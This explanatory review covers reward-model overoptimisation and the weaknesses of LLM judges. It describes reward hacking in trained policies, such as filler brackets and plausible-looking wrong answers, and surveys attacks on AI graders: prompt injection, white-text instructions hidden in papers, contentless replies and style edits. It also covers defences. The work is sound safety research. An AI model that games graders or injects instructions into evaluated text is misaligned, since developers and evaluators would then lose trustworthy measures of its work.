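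Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach for each number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99% of the variation, while one based on √M explained 80%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the result is stronger evidence that returns from more data diminish sharply than it is for the exact formula. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong, but they have not yet tested it with human raters or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

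According to the formula, the safe amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. If K is much smaller than log(pM), developers leave some of the information in the comparisons unused. If K is much larger, the extra optimisation can't bring any improvement that the data support, and the policy may start exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

### When a KL penalty fails

The usual protection against overoptimisation is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

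average proxy score − λ × KL

where λ sets the price. The idea is that the reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, so the policy should stay close to them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty scored higher on the proxy but no better on the gold model, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

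Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty gives no protection in some cases. They model the proxy as true quality plus an error. An error has a *heavy tail* if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can get a huge average score by occasionally producing an output with an enormous error and otherwise behaving as before.

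Suppose a policy aims to raise its average proxy score by about 10 in this way. It could make 1% of its outputs ones with an error above 1,000, or make one output in 100,000 one with an error above a million. The price depends on how rare such outputs were under the original policy:

| Share of outputs changed | Error on those outputs | KL if the chance of an error above t was 1/t³ | KL if the chance was e^(−t) |
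|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | over 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail (third column), the policy can get the same score from larger, rarer errors, and the penalty shrinks towards zero as the errors become rarer. However high λ is, the reward gained this way can still exceed the penalty. True quality stays about the same because nearly all the outputs are unchanged. With the exponential tail, the penalty stays near 10 however the policy balances the size of the errors against their frequency.

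Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then a policy trained with a small enough penalty reaches any level of quality. They found that the scores two open reward models gave to thousands of sampled texts were mostly consistent with light tails, but one of the plots was ambiguous, and rare extremes are hard to find by sampling.

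If reward models have light tails, the fall in Gao and colleagues' curves needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, because the outputs that a reward model overrates most may have features that people dislike. In their example, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes no error on outputs more than 1 point from the average, but its errors on the other, ordinary outputs have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and neither quality nor error has a heavy tail. Yet a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to an ordinary output with a large positive error, since an error five standard deviations out is far more likely than a quality ten standard deviations out. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore never leads to the excellent outputs.

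One remedy for heavy tails is to cap the reward, so that no single output can receive an extremely high score. This suits a reward model whose extreme scores are probably mistakes, but it works badly when extreme outcomes are real. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a trading system with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Several reward models instead of one

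Since reward models trained on the same data make different mistakes, developers can train several and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with *ensembles* of five. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time, so in some runs the researchers also flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels. They combined the five scores in three ways:

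- the mean
- the lowest score, so that one sceptical model is enough to hold an output back
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the five scores

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement between its models led to no overoptimisation. Averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy, because one model that badly overrates a response can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

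Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences and came to a less hopeful conclusion. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so a model's scores for a prompt can all shift by any constant without changing the loss. The lowest score in an ensemble may therefore just come from the model with the lowest zero point. They fixed this by adding a small term to the loss that keeps scores near zero. They then compared ensembles whose members differed only in their training on the ratings with ensembles whose members also differed in their initial training on general text. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the original policy's in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with the first kind of ensemble and 90% with the second.

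The ensemble helped, but some mistakes survived because all five of its reward models made them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose from about 8%, the rate in the human-rated data, to roughly 50%. A model trained to write high-quality summaries doubled their length. One trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the number of claims that could be wrong.

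Each ensemble member's error can be split into a part that all members share and a part of its own. Averaging k members divides the variance of the individual part by k but leaves the shared part unchanged. Penalising disagreement doesn't reduce the shared part either, because members that make the same error agree with each other. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) examines how a limited search can exploit the error that remains. Training makes the problem worse by moving the policy towards outputs far from the rated data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Ensembles of LLM judges, which a later section covers, can also share errors.

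A held-out check can also miss the grader's errors if it was trained on the same ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with both the larger reward model, which was trained on the same ratings as the grader, and a general language model, which was not. Checking with the general model revealed more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

### Benchmarks and cautious starting points

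Before training a policy against a reward model, developers can test the model on benchmarks, which usually measure how often it prefers the better of two responses. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that results on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies trained on the models. That fits with Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models, which were almost equally accurate on rated pairs yet chose different responses. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing many good and bad responses to each prompt, drawn from a variety of language models, and keeping the good and bad responses as similar as possible except in correctness. Otherwise a reward model can score well by favouring a style. They also warn against designing a benchmark only to predict overoptimisation, since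 the benchmarks that predicted it best were worse at predicting performance on some tasks.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that another precaution, starting from a policy that has stayed close to familiar behaviour, can backfire. They trained a policy with 14 billion parameters on AI-generated preferences at three levels of caution, then optimised each version against an ensemble of three reward models while checking its answers to school mathematics problems. Their measure of damage, which adds up the amounts by which the proxy ran ahead of real accuracy, was 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

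This evidence is weak because it rests on three settings and one family of models. The more cautious versions also had a different KL penalty in the second stage, so the starting point was not the only difference. The measurements don't support the proposed explanation, which is that caution makes the policy's outputs less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. Measured variety was nearly identical in all three versions, and the most cautious one produced outputs closer to that data. The result is a reason to test the common assumption that a cautious start is safer, but it is too weak to justify abandoning that assumption.

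### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors and did not seem alarming at the time.

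Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced them to an optional "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creatures higher. Rogero describes this grader as a reward model, while OpenAI calls it only a "reward signal".

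The grader had evidently learned to treat mentions of creatures as a sign of playfulness, much as other reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Responses with goblins scored slightly higher, so training made them more common. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the model was trying to please a grader.

The habit, which came from a small error in one grader, spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company also reused some of the models' outputs as examples for later training. When it searched the examples for GPT-5.5, a model that never offered the Nerdy personality, it found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

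OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed that it mentioned goblins unusually often as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to curb this.

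## Can people who submit work fool a language model that marks it?

Nobody set out to fool the grader that rewarded goblins, but some people have a reason to fool an LLM judge. A student wants a better mark, a researcher wants a favourable review, and a company wants its chatbot at the top of a leaderboard. They can tailor the work they submit to the judge.

An LLM judge gets the marking criteria and the submitted work in a single stream of text, whereas a human marker gets them separately, from an employer and a student, and doesn't confuse them. The developer's criteria usually come first, and the model bases its verdict on the whole text. Labels can show where the work begins and ends, but a submitter can imitate them because they are also text. An instruction to the judge, a false claim or an attractive layout can therefore affect the score.

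### Instructions addressed to the judge

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that a model is only supposed to process. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tried four kinds of injection on five judges and four tasks, including code review. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison. A simple instruction to give a high score succeeded 57.5% of the time against Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 66.7% of the time against a smaller version. A program that kept refining the injected text in response to the judge's scores reached 73.8%. Attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus succeeded less often, at rates of 27–44% according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026).

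Simple injections work far less often on newer judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) added a note to the worse answer in each of 300 pairs, claiming that someone had already checked the answer and found it correct. The prompt told every judge to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed only 0.4–2.3% of correct verdicts by Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but 77.3% of those by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer.

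That test used fixed wording, but a real attacker could keep changing it. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that frontier models and the best defences remain vulnerable to injections that adapt to them.

### Short phrases and empty replies

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* by Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) was the first study of attacks on LLM judges. They used a small open model, FlanT5, to search for short phrases that would raise the score of any text, then added the phrases to texts for larger models to mark, including GPT-3.5. As few as four words could make these judges give top marks regardless of the text.

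The phrases worked much less well when the judge compared two texts. In a comparison, a phrase has to make the judge answer "the first" when the attacker's text comes first and "the second" when it comes second, and one phrase can't easily do both.

People can also fool a language model that compares answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives every question the same irrelevant reply, which the researchers designed to cheat. It achieved a win rate of 86.5%, after a correction for length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each answer with another model's.

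A judge can also pass an empty reply when it has the correct answer in front of it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched. They tried ten responses that contained no answer at all. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings that announce a solution without giving one. On a set of general-knowledge and reasoning questions, the false-accept rates were:

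| Judge | Average over the ten replies | Worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute this to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the response, which larger models do more. Such a judge may approve a submission it hasn't checked because its own solution matches the correct answer. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several runs, did not reliably help.

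Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges. They added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary examples. The added sentences included none of the ten test replies, yet the retrained judges almost never accepted those replies on the questions above. On a second set of questions, the larger judge still accepted some of them about 5% of the time.

Blocking a list of known replies would be a poor substitute for this training, because an automatic search can find new ones. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a search that needs no examples to start from. The search covered 24 combinations of judge and dataset, using six open judges. In 22 of them, it found sets of contentless replies with a false-accept rate above 90%, compared with 54–72% for Zhao and colleagues' ten replies.

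### Persuasion and style

Persuasive language can raise the score a language model gives to a wrong answer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, took incorrect solutions from six mathematics benchmarks and added one of seven kinds of persuasion, such as flattery, pity or an appeal to authority, leaving the rest of the solution unchanged. Scores rose by up to 8% on average. Appeals to consistency had the largest effect, and combining techniques increased it. Larger models were not much more resistant, and adding a warning to the prompt did not solve the problem.

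The best judges of late 2026 still have this weakness, even though they mostly ignore direct orders. Subramanian found that adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts, including those of Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91% of verdicts. The results hardly changed when Subramanian counted only the rewrites that two of the tested judges, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, both considered the same in content as the originals. The bias against emotional tone does little to help a submitter pass off bad work, but a submitter could use it against a rival whose answer they can edit.

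*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a program that searches for style edits that raise a language model judge's score. BITE starts from a good answer and chooses from eight kinds of edit, such as a change of length or tone. A language model makes the edit, the judge scores the result, and BITE learns which edits raise the score. With 25 tries per answer, it got a higher score in more than 65% of cases, typically by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale. The five judges tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. A language model rated most of the edited answers as more than 90% similar in meaning to the originals. Adjusting scores for features such as length and headings, as some leaderboards do, barely reduced the gains.

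BITE's learning may matter less than the number of tries. In Yang and colleagues' test on research papers, BITE raised DeepSeek-R1's average review score from 5.67 to 7.63, while choosing the edits at random raised it to 7.31. A submitter who can query the judge repeatedly could therefore get most of the benefit without a program that learns which edits to choose. Some of the gain may also be luck, since a judge's scores vary and the best of 25 will tend to be higher than the judge would usually give.

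### Changing the marking scheme

Students and authors can't normally edit the rubric, but whoever maintains a benchmark or a training pipeline can. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) considers an editor who can change only the rubric's wording, not the judge or the answers. The edited rubric must still give good results on the benchmark that developers use to check the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues report that, on material that nobody checks, such edits reduced the judge's accuracy by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics as better written than the originals, so an ordinary review would probably approve them.

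Editing a grader's rubric is tampering because it alters the grader's inputs, but an edit can do harm even if the editor isn't malicious. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that language models judging safety also change their verdicts when someone innocently rephrases the rubric without changing its meaning.

Judges can also ignore a complete change in the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and kept the answers the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of the pairs in one set and 32.2% in another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria and people checked only a sample, so some may have been faulty, but probably not most. A judge that relies mainly on its own idea of a good answer would ignore many such reversals, and careful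 wording could still change its closer decisions.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In 2025, *Nature* reported that authors had hidden instructions in their papers as white text on a white background. A human reviewer would not see them, but *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) explains that text-extraction software passes them on to a language model. The authors hoped that some reviewers would have a chatbot do the review, whether or not the rules allowed it.

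That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared that hiding a prompt to get a favourable review is misconduct. ICML did not allow reviewers to use language models to write reviews, but its *Publication Ethics* compares hiding a prompt to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer is forbidden to take it. The organisers found a handful of cases among accepted papers but let them stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. Later conferences were stricter. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author whose paper was rejected over a hidden prompt by a major conference whose rules did not explicitly forbid one. The 2026 rules of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, class hidden instructions as research misconduct.

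It is less clear that the prompts worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added one of the prompts found in real papers to two papers that ICLR had rejected, then asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. The reviews still listed weaknesses, although the prompt asked the model to leave them out. The request for a positive review had no clear effect, because GPT-4o rated both papers very highly even without it. Two papers are a very small sample, and *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), which used a larger set of real reviews, concluded that simple hidden prompts pose a high risk of manipulation.

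Conference organisers then used the same weakness to catch reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML hid an instruction in every submitted paper for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but had used them to write 795 reviews. They rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted.

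In tests before the deadline, most frontier models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. An attempt to get a better score would probably succeed less often, because the instruction asked only for two odd phrases, which is harmless, and a chatbot that a reviewer consults in private has no developer's prompt warning it about manipulation.

The tactic can also hurt honest authors. NeurIPS, a third conference, hid similar instructions in its 2026 submissions. Sören Auer, one of its reviewers, told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the instructions (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

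### Student programs

Some universities use language models to mark programming assignments. For *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) collected about 25,000 student programs from real courses, chose incorrect ones, and used more than 20 techniques to add manipulative text to them. Six models then marked the programs out of 100. An attack succeeded if it raised the mark more than 15% above what the rubric justified. Because the researchers added the text themselves, the results measure how vulnerable the models are, not how often students cheat.

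The most effective technique was to give the marker a lenient role to play. It succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-4.1 Mini and 58.2% of the time against a small Gemma 3 model, the most resistant. Averaged over all techniques, the success rate ranged from 23.9% for Gemma to 65.8% for Llama 3.1. But false evidence, such as a claim that the program had passed all its tests, lowered the marks one model gave.

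The added text did not change what the programs did. Correctness was worth 60 of the 100 marks, and a marker that ran the programs could have tested this without relying on comments about them.

### Why some tricks carry over between judges

Students and authors often can't practise on the judge that will mark their work, so they have to practise on another model. Raina and colleagues' phrases that worked on FlanT5 also worked on larger judges, and Maloyan and Namiot found that 50.5–62.6% of successful injections also worked on other models. In an attack called JudgeDeceiver, described by Al Masoud and colleagues, text optimised on the open model Llama 3 8B fooled Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time and GPT-4 79% of the time. But Yang and colleagues found that an answer whose style suited one judge usually did not get a higher score from another.

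One likely reason is that all LLM judges have learned to follow instructions but differ more in how they score formatting. An order that works on one judge therefore has a fair chance of working on the next. Extra special characters, however, raised the scores given by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 but lowered those given by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The exceptions fit this explanation, since all five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and italics.

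The way researchers searched for the attacks probably matters too. Raina and colleagues wanted a phrase that worked on any text, which ruled out tricks that work on only one. BITE tailors its edits to one judge's scores for one answer, so it also picks up that judge's quirks and lucky scores. Yang and colleagues add that some models learn from the output of others and may inherit their preferences. This could explain why the edits carried over better in some directions than in others, and particularly well from Qwen3.

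The age of the judges may also be part of the answer. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried Raina and colleagues' method on five more recent judges, and average scores changed by between −0.1 and +0.5 points out of 10. They had cut the search short to save money, so these changes may understate the method's effect. Settling the question would require testing phrases and style edits on the same pairs of judges, which none of these studies did.

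### Filters, detectors and committees

Li and colleagues tested seven defences against 15 attacks, mainly using the open model OpenChat 3.5 as the judge. They counted an attack as successful if the score rose even slightly more than the change in the text's quality could explain. Without a defence, the attacks on translation tasks succeeded about 60% of the time on average.

The most effective defence was *retokenisation*, which breaks words into unusual pieces before the judge reads them, to disrupt the wording an attack depends on. It cut the average success rate of attacks to 16.67%, while adding separators or reminders to the prompt left the average above 60%. However, an attack that combined several tricks still succeeded every time against retokenisation, and the unusual pieces can make the judge worse at marking honest work.

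Another approach is to detect manipulated texts and refuse to mark them. Two filters that measured how surprising the text was to a language model were right 48% and 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Asking a language model whether the text looked manipulated was right 66% of the time, but it was worst at spotting some of the most dangerous attacks:

| Attack | Success without a defence | Share that the language model detected |
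|---|---|---|
| Strings found by a mathematical search (GCG) | 10% | 100% |
| Several tricks combined | 100% | 57% |
| Texts that a language model refined using the judge's feedback (AdvEval) | 87% | 13% |

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that many defences against prompt injection look for instructions, so they also miss false statements that the model is merely meant to believe. One such defence marks all untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the developer's instructions. This cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50% to below 2%, but an attacker who learns the marking scheme can copy it. False statements don't always work, however. In one experiment, comments claiming that someone had already audited the code made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight models that reviewed it.

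Developers can also choose a prompt for the judge that makes attacks less likely to succeed. In Li and colleagues' tests, one attack on the open model Mistral 7B succeeded 37.5% of the time with one common prompt and 96.25% of the time with another. With a prompt that they had optimised for robustness, the attack succeeded 14.17% of the time.

Asking the model to compare two answers instead of scoring one also makes it harder to fool. The combined attack raised Llama 3.3 70B's scores 97% of the time but won only 3% of comparisons. Those comparisons were against a reference answer, though, and a bad answer may win more often against another bad one.

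Al Masoud and colleagues consider a committee of different models the strongest defence they reviewed. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest injection attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against a committee of three and 26.8% against a committee of five. Al Masoud and colleagues report a success rate of 10–19% against a committee of seven.

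Adding judges helps only if most of them would resist the attack. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of being fooled, an attack fools a majority of three judges 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13% of the time. At 60%, the figures rise to 65% and 71%, so the larger committee is easier to fool. If the same text fools either all the judges or none of them, a committee is no safer than a single judge. Committees should therefore work better against style edits fitted to one judge than against injections that also fool the others.

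## Does training against a language-model judge make answers more correct?

Some students and authors deliberately exploit weaknesses in a judge. Training can lead a policy to exploit the same kind of weakness, even if it has no information that it is being judged, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small policies on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, also a small model, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored the response from 1 to 5. When the smaller policy trained without any protection, its scores rose sharply, but its accuracy on new problems peaked early and then fell. It had begun to fill its answers with superfluous brackets and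 HTML tags, and the judge scored these answers highly even though it had been given the correct answer.

| Training | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no protection | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, with a KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, with gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program that checks the answer, no protection | 52.1% | 72.9% |

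Training against a weak judge can therefore improve a policy considerably, but it can also do serious damage. The larger policy lost nearly all its accuracy when it trained without protection, though this result comes from a single run.

*Gradient regularisation* worked better than the KL penalty. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's internal numbers raises the score fastest, and its length measures how steep the rise is. Training then maximises

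average proxy score − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument for it is that true quality seldom changes abruptly between similar answers, so a score that does is probably wrong. If a few odd brackets turn a low mark into a high one, the score has a sharp peak there, and the penalty steers training towards flatter ground. In the unprotected runs, the gradient grew as the reward hacking began.

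The penalty can't detect a flat error, such as a judge's tendency to overrate a broad range of similar answers. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could even cause reward hacking in such cases, though they did not see this happen.

### Wrong answers that look right

Anyone who reads the answers can easily spot stray brackets. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes training that produced wrong answers that looked normal.

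The method was *self-play*, in which one model both writes the answers and judges them, without access to the correct ones. Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a pass. Zhou then paired passing answers with failing answers to the same question, trained the model to favour the passing ones, and ran the cycle again. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first, so that there were plenty of errors for the judge to catch or miss.

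The held-out check was a program that compared the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions with the published answers. Over the two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed around 0.9 and accuracy still did not improve.

The false-accept rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89 when the original, untrained model marked a sample of the answers, so the judge becoming more lenient as training changed the model does not fully explain the rise. The wrong answers that the original model accepted after training contained arithmetic errors but were neatly laid out and, on average, shorter than before.

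As a control, Zhou repeated the training with the program's verdicts as the reward. The gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed during this training, so the judge's rewards had caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 0.03. This short training taught the model little even with a perfect grader, so the judge was at most only part of the reason for the lack of progress.

### When a lenient judge does little harm

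The damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let EM (for "exact match") be its accuracy, FPR the judge's false-accept rate and FNR the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes the correct answers that it doesn't reject and the wrong answers that it falsely accepts:

pass rate = EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR

Subtracting EM from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

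gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR

Before training, exact-match accuracy (EM) was 0.209 and the judge's false positive rate (FPR) was 0.651. The judge accepted 0.964 of the correct answers, so its false negative rate (FNR) was 0.036. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the accuracy is therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507. Adding the accuracy of 0.209 gives a pass rate of 0.716, which is what Zhou measured.

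The gap can't be larger than 1 − EM, the share of answers that are wrong. This is a matter of arithmetic, because no judge can pass more than all of the answers. The experiments show how close training comes to that limit:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| School mathematics, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
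| TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

In the second setting, the judge was still poor and accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. This did little harm because only about one in six answers was wrong. On TruthfulQA, the judge slightly understated the policy's accuracy.

The main experiment is thus an unfavourable case, since few developers would prevent a model from reasoning about arithmetic. But developers also train models on problems near the limit of the models' ability, where wrong answers are common even with reasoning.

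Inflation doesn't always occur, even when accuracy is low. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose well ahead of accuracy in three runs, but there was no inflation in the other two. The effect was also weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

### Why three judges accepted the same wrong answers

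Developers might hope that judges from different companies would catch each other's mistakes. Zhou had three models mark the Qwen policy's answers and accepted an answer only if all three passed it. The last row of the table shows the product of the three individual rates, which is the rate expected if the judges made their mistakes independently.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
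|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if independent | 24% | 47% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. On average, all three judges accepted 65% of the wrong answers after self-play.

Each judge accepts so many wrong answers that, even if their mistakes were independent, all of them would pass nearly half, which accounts for most of the 55%. The judges' mistakes do overlap more than chance would predict, but this overlap was larger before training than after it. Self-play led the policy to give more answers that all the judges wrongly accept, but it did not create their shared weakness.

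Zhou's explanation is that judges without a reference answer all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. They do so 36.5% of the time because they all tend to accept the plausible ones.

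The general result writes s for an answer's plausibility and qᵢ(s) for the chance that judge i accepts a wrong answer of that plausibility:

average of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × (average of q₃)

This requires that a single quality s influences all the judges, that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as s rises, and that the judges err independently among answers with the same s. The last assumption favors the committee, because any further connection between the judges would make the committee perform worse. It also follows that if every judge is nearly certain to accept the most plausible wrong answers, no voting rule can reject them unless it counts approval against an answer.

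The first assumption is the most doubtful. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, which is consistent with a shared influence but also with a lot of disagreement. The argument doesn't apply to a judge that actually checks the sum, because that judge responds to something other than plausibility.

Training against the whole committee did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen model that was not used in the training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%.

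### Making the judge answer first

Zhou next told the Qwen judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer when unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In *commit-first* judging, the judge can still see the policy's answer but must write down its own before comparing the two. The policy's answer passes only if they match. This cut the false-accept rate to 1.2%.

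A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-accept rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. When the judge was merely instructed to solve the problem, its false-accept rate was 71.9%, so the answer it was grading must have influenced its verdict.

Part of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the model that solved the problems independently could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on. An ordinary judge with the same allowance might have caught more errors.

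Zhou also based the training reward on a judge that solved each problem independently, without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The inflation disappeared, but accuracy again stayed flat.

Commit-first judging works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming problems, without any training, by using a judge's verdicts to choose among 16 candidate programs. Committing first reduced the gap between verdicts and hidden test results from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

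Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in twelve rounds of eight, and the two best from each round served as models for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from the judge. A separate set of hidden tests measured whether the program really worked. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden test, in two runs for each method:

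| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

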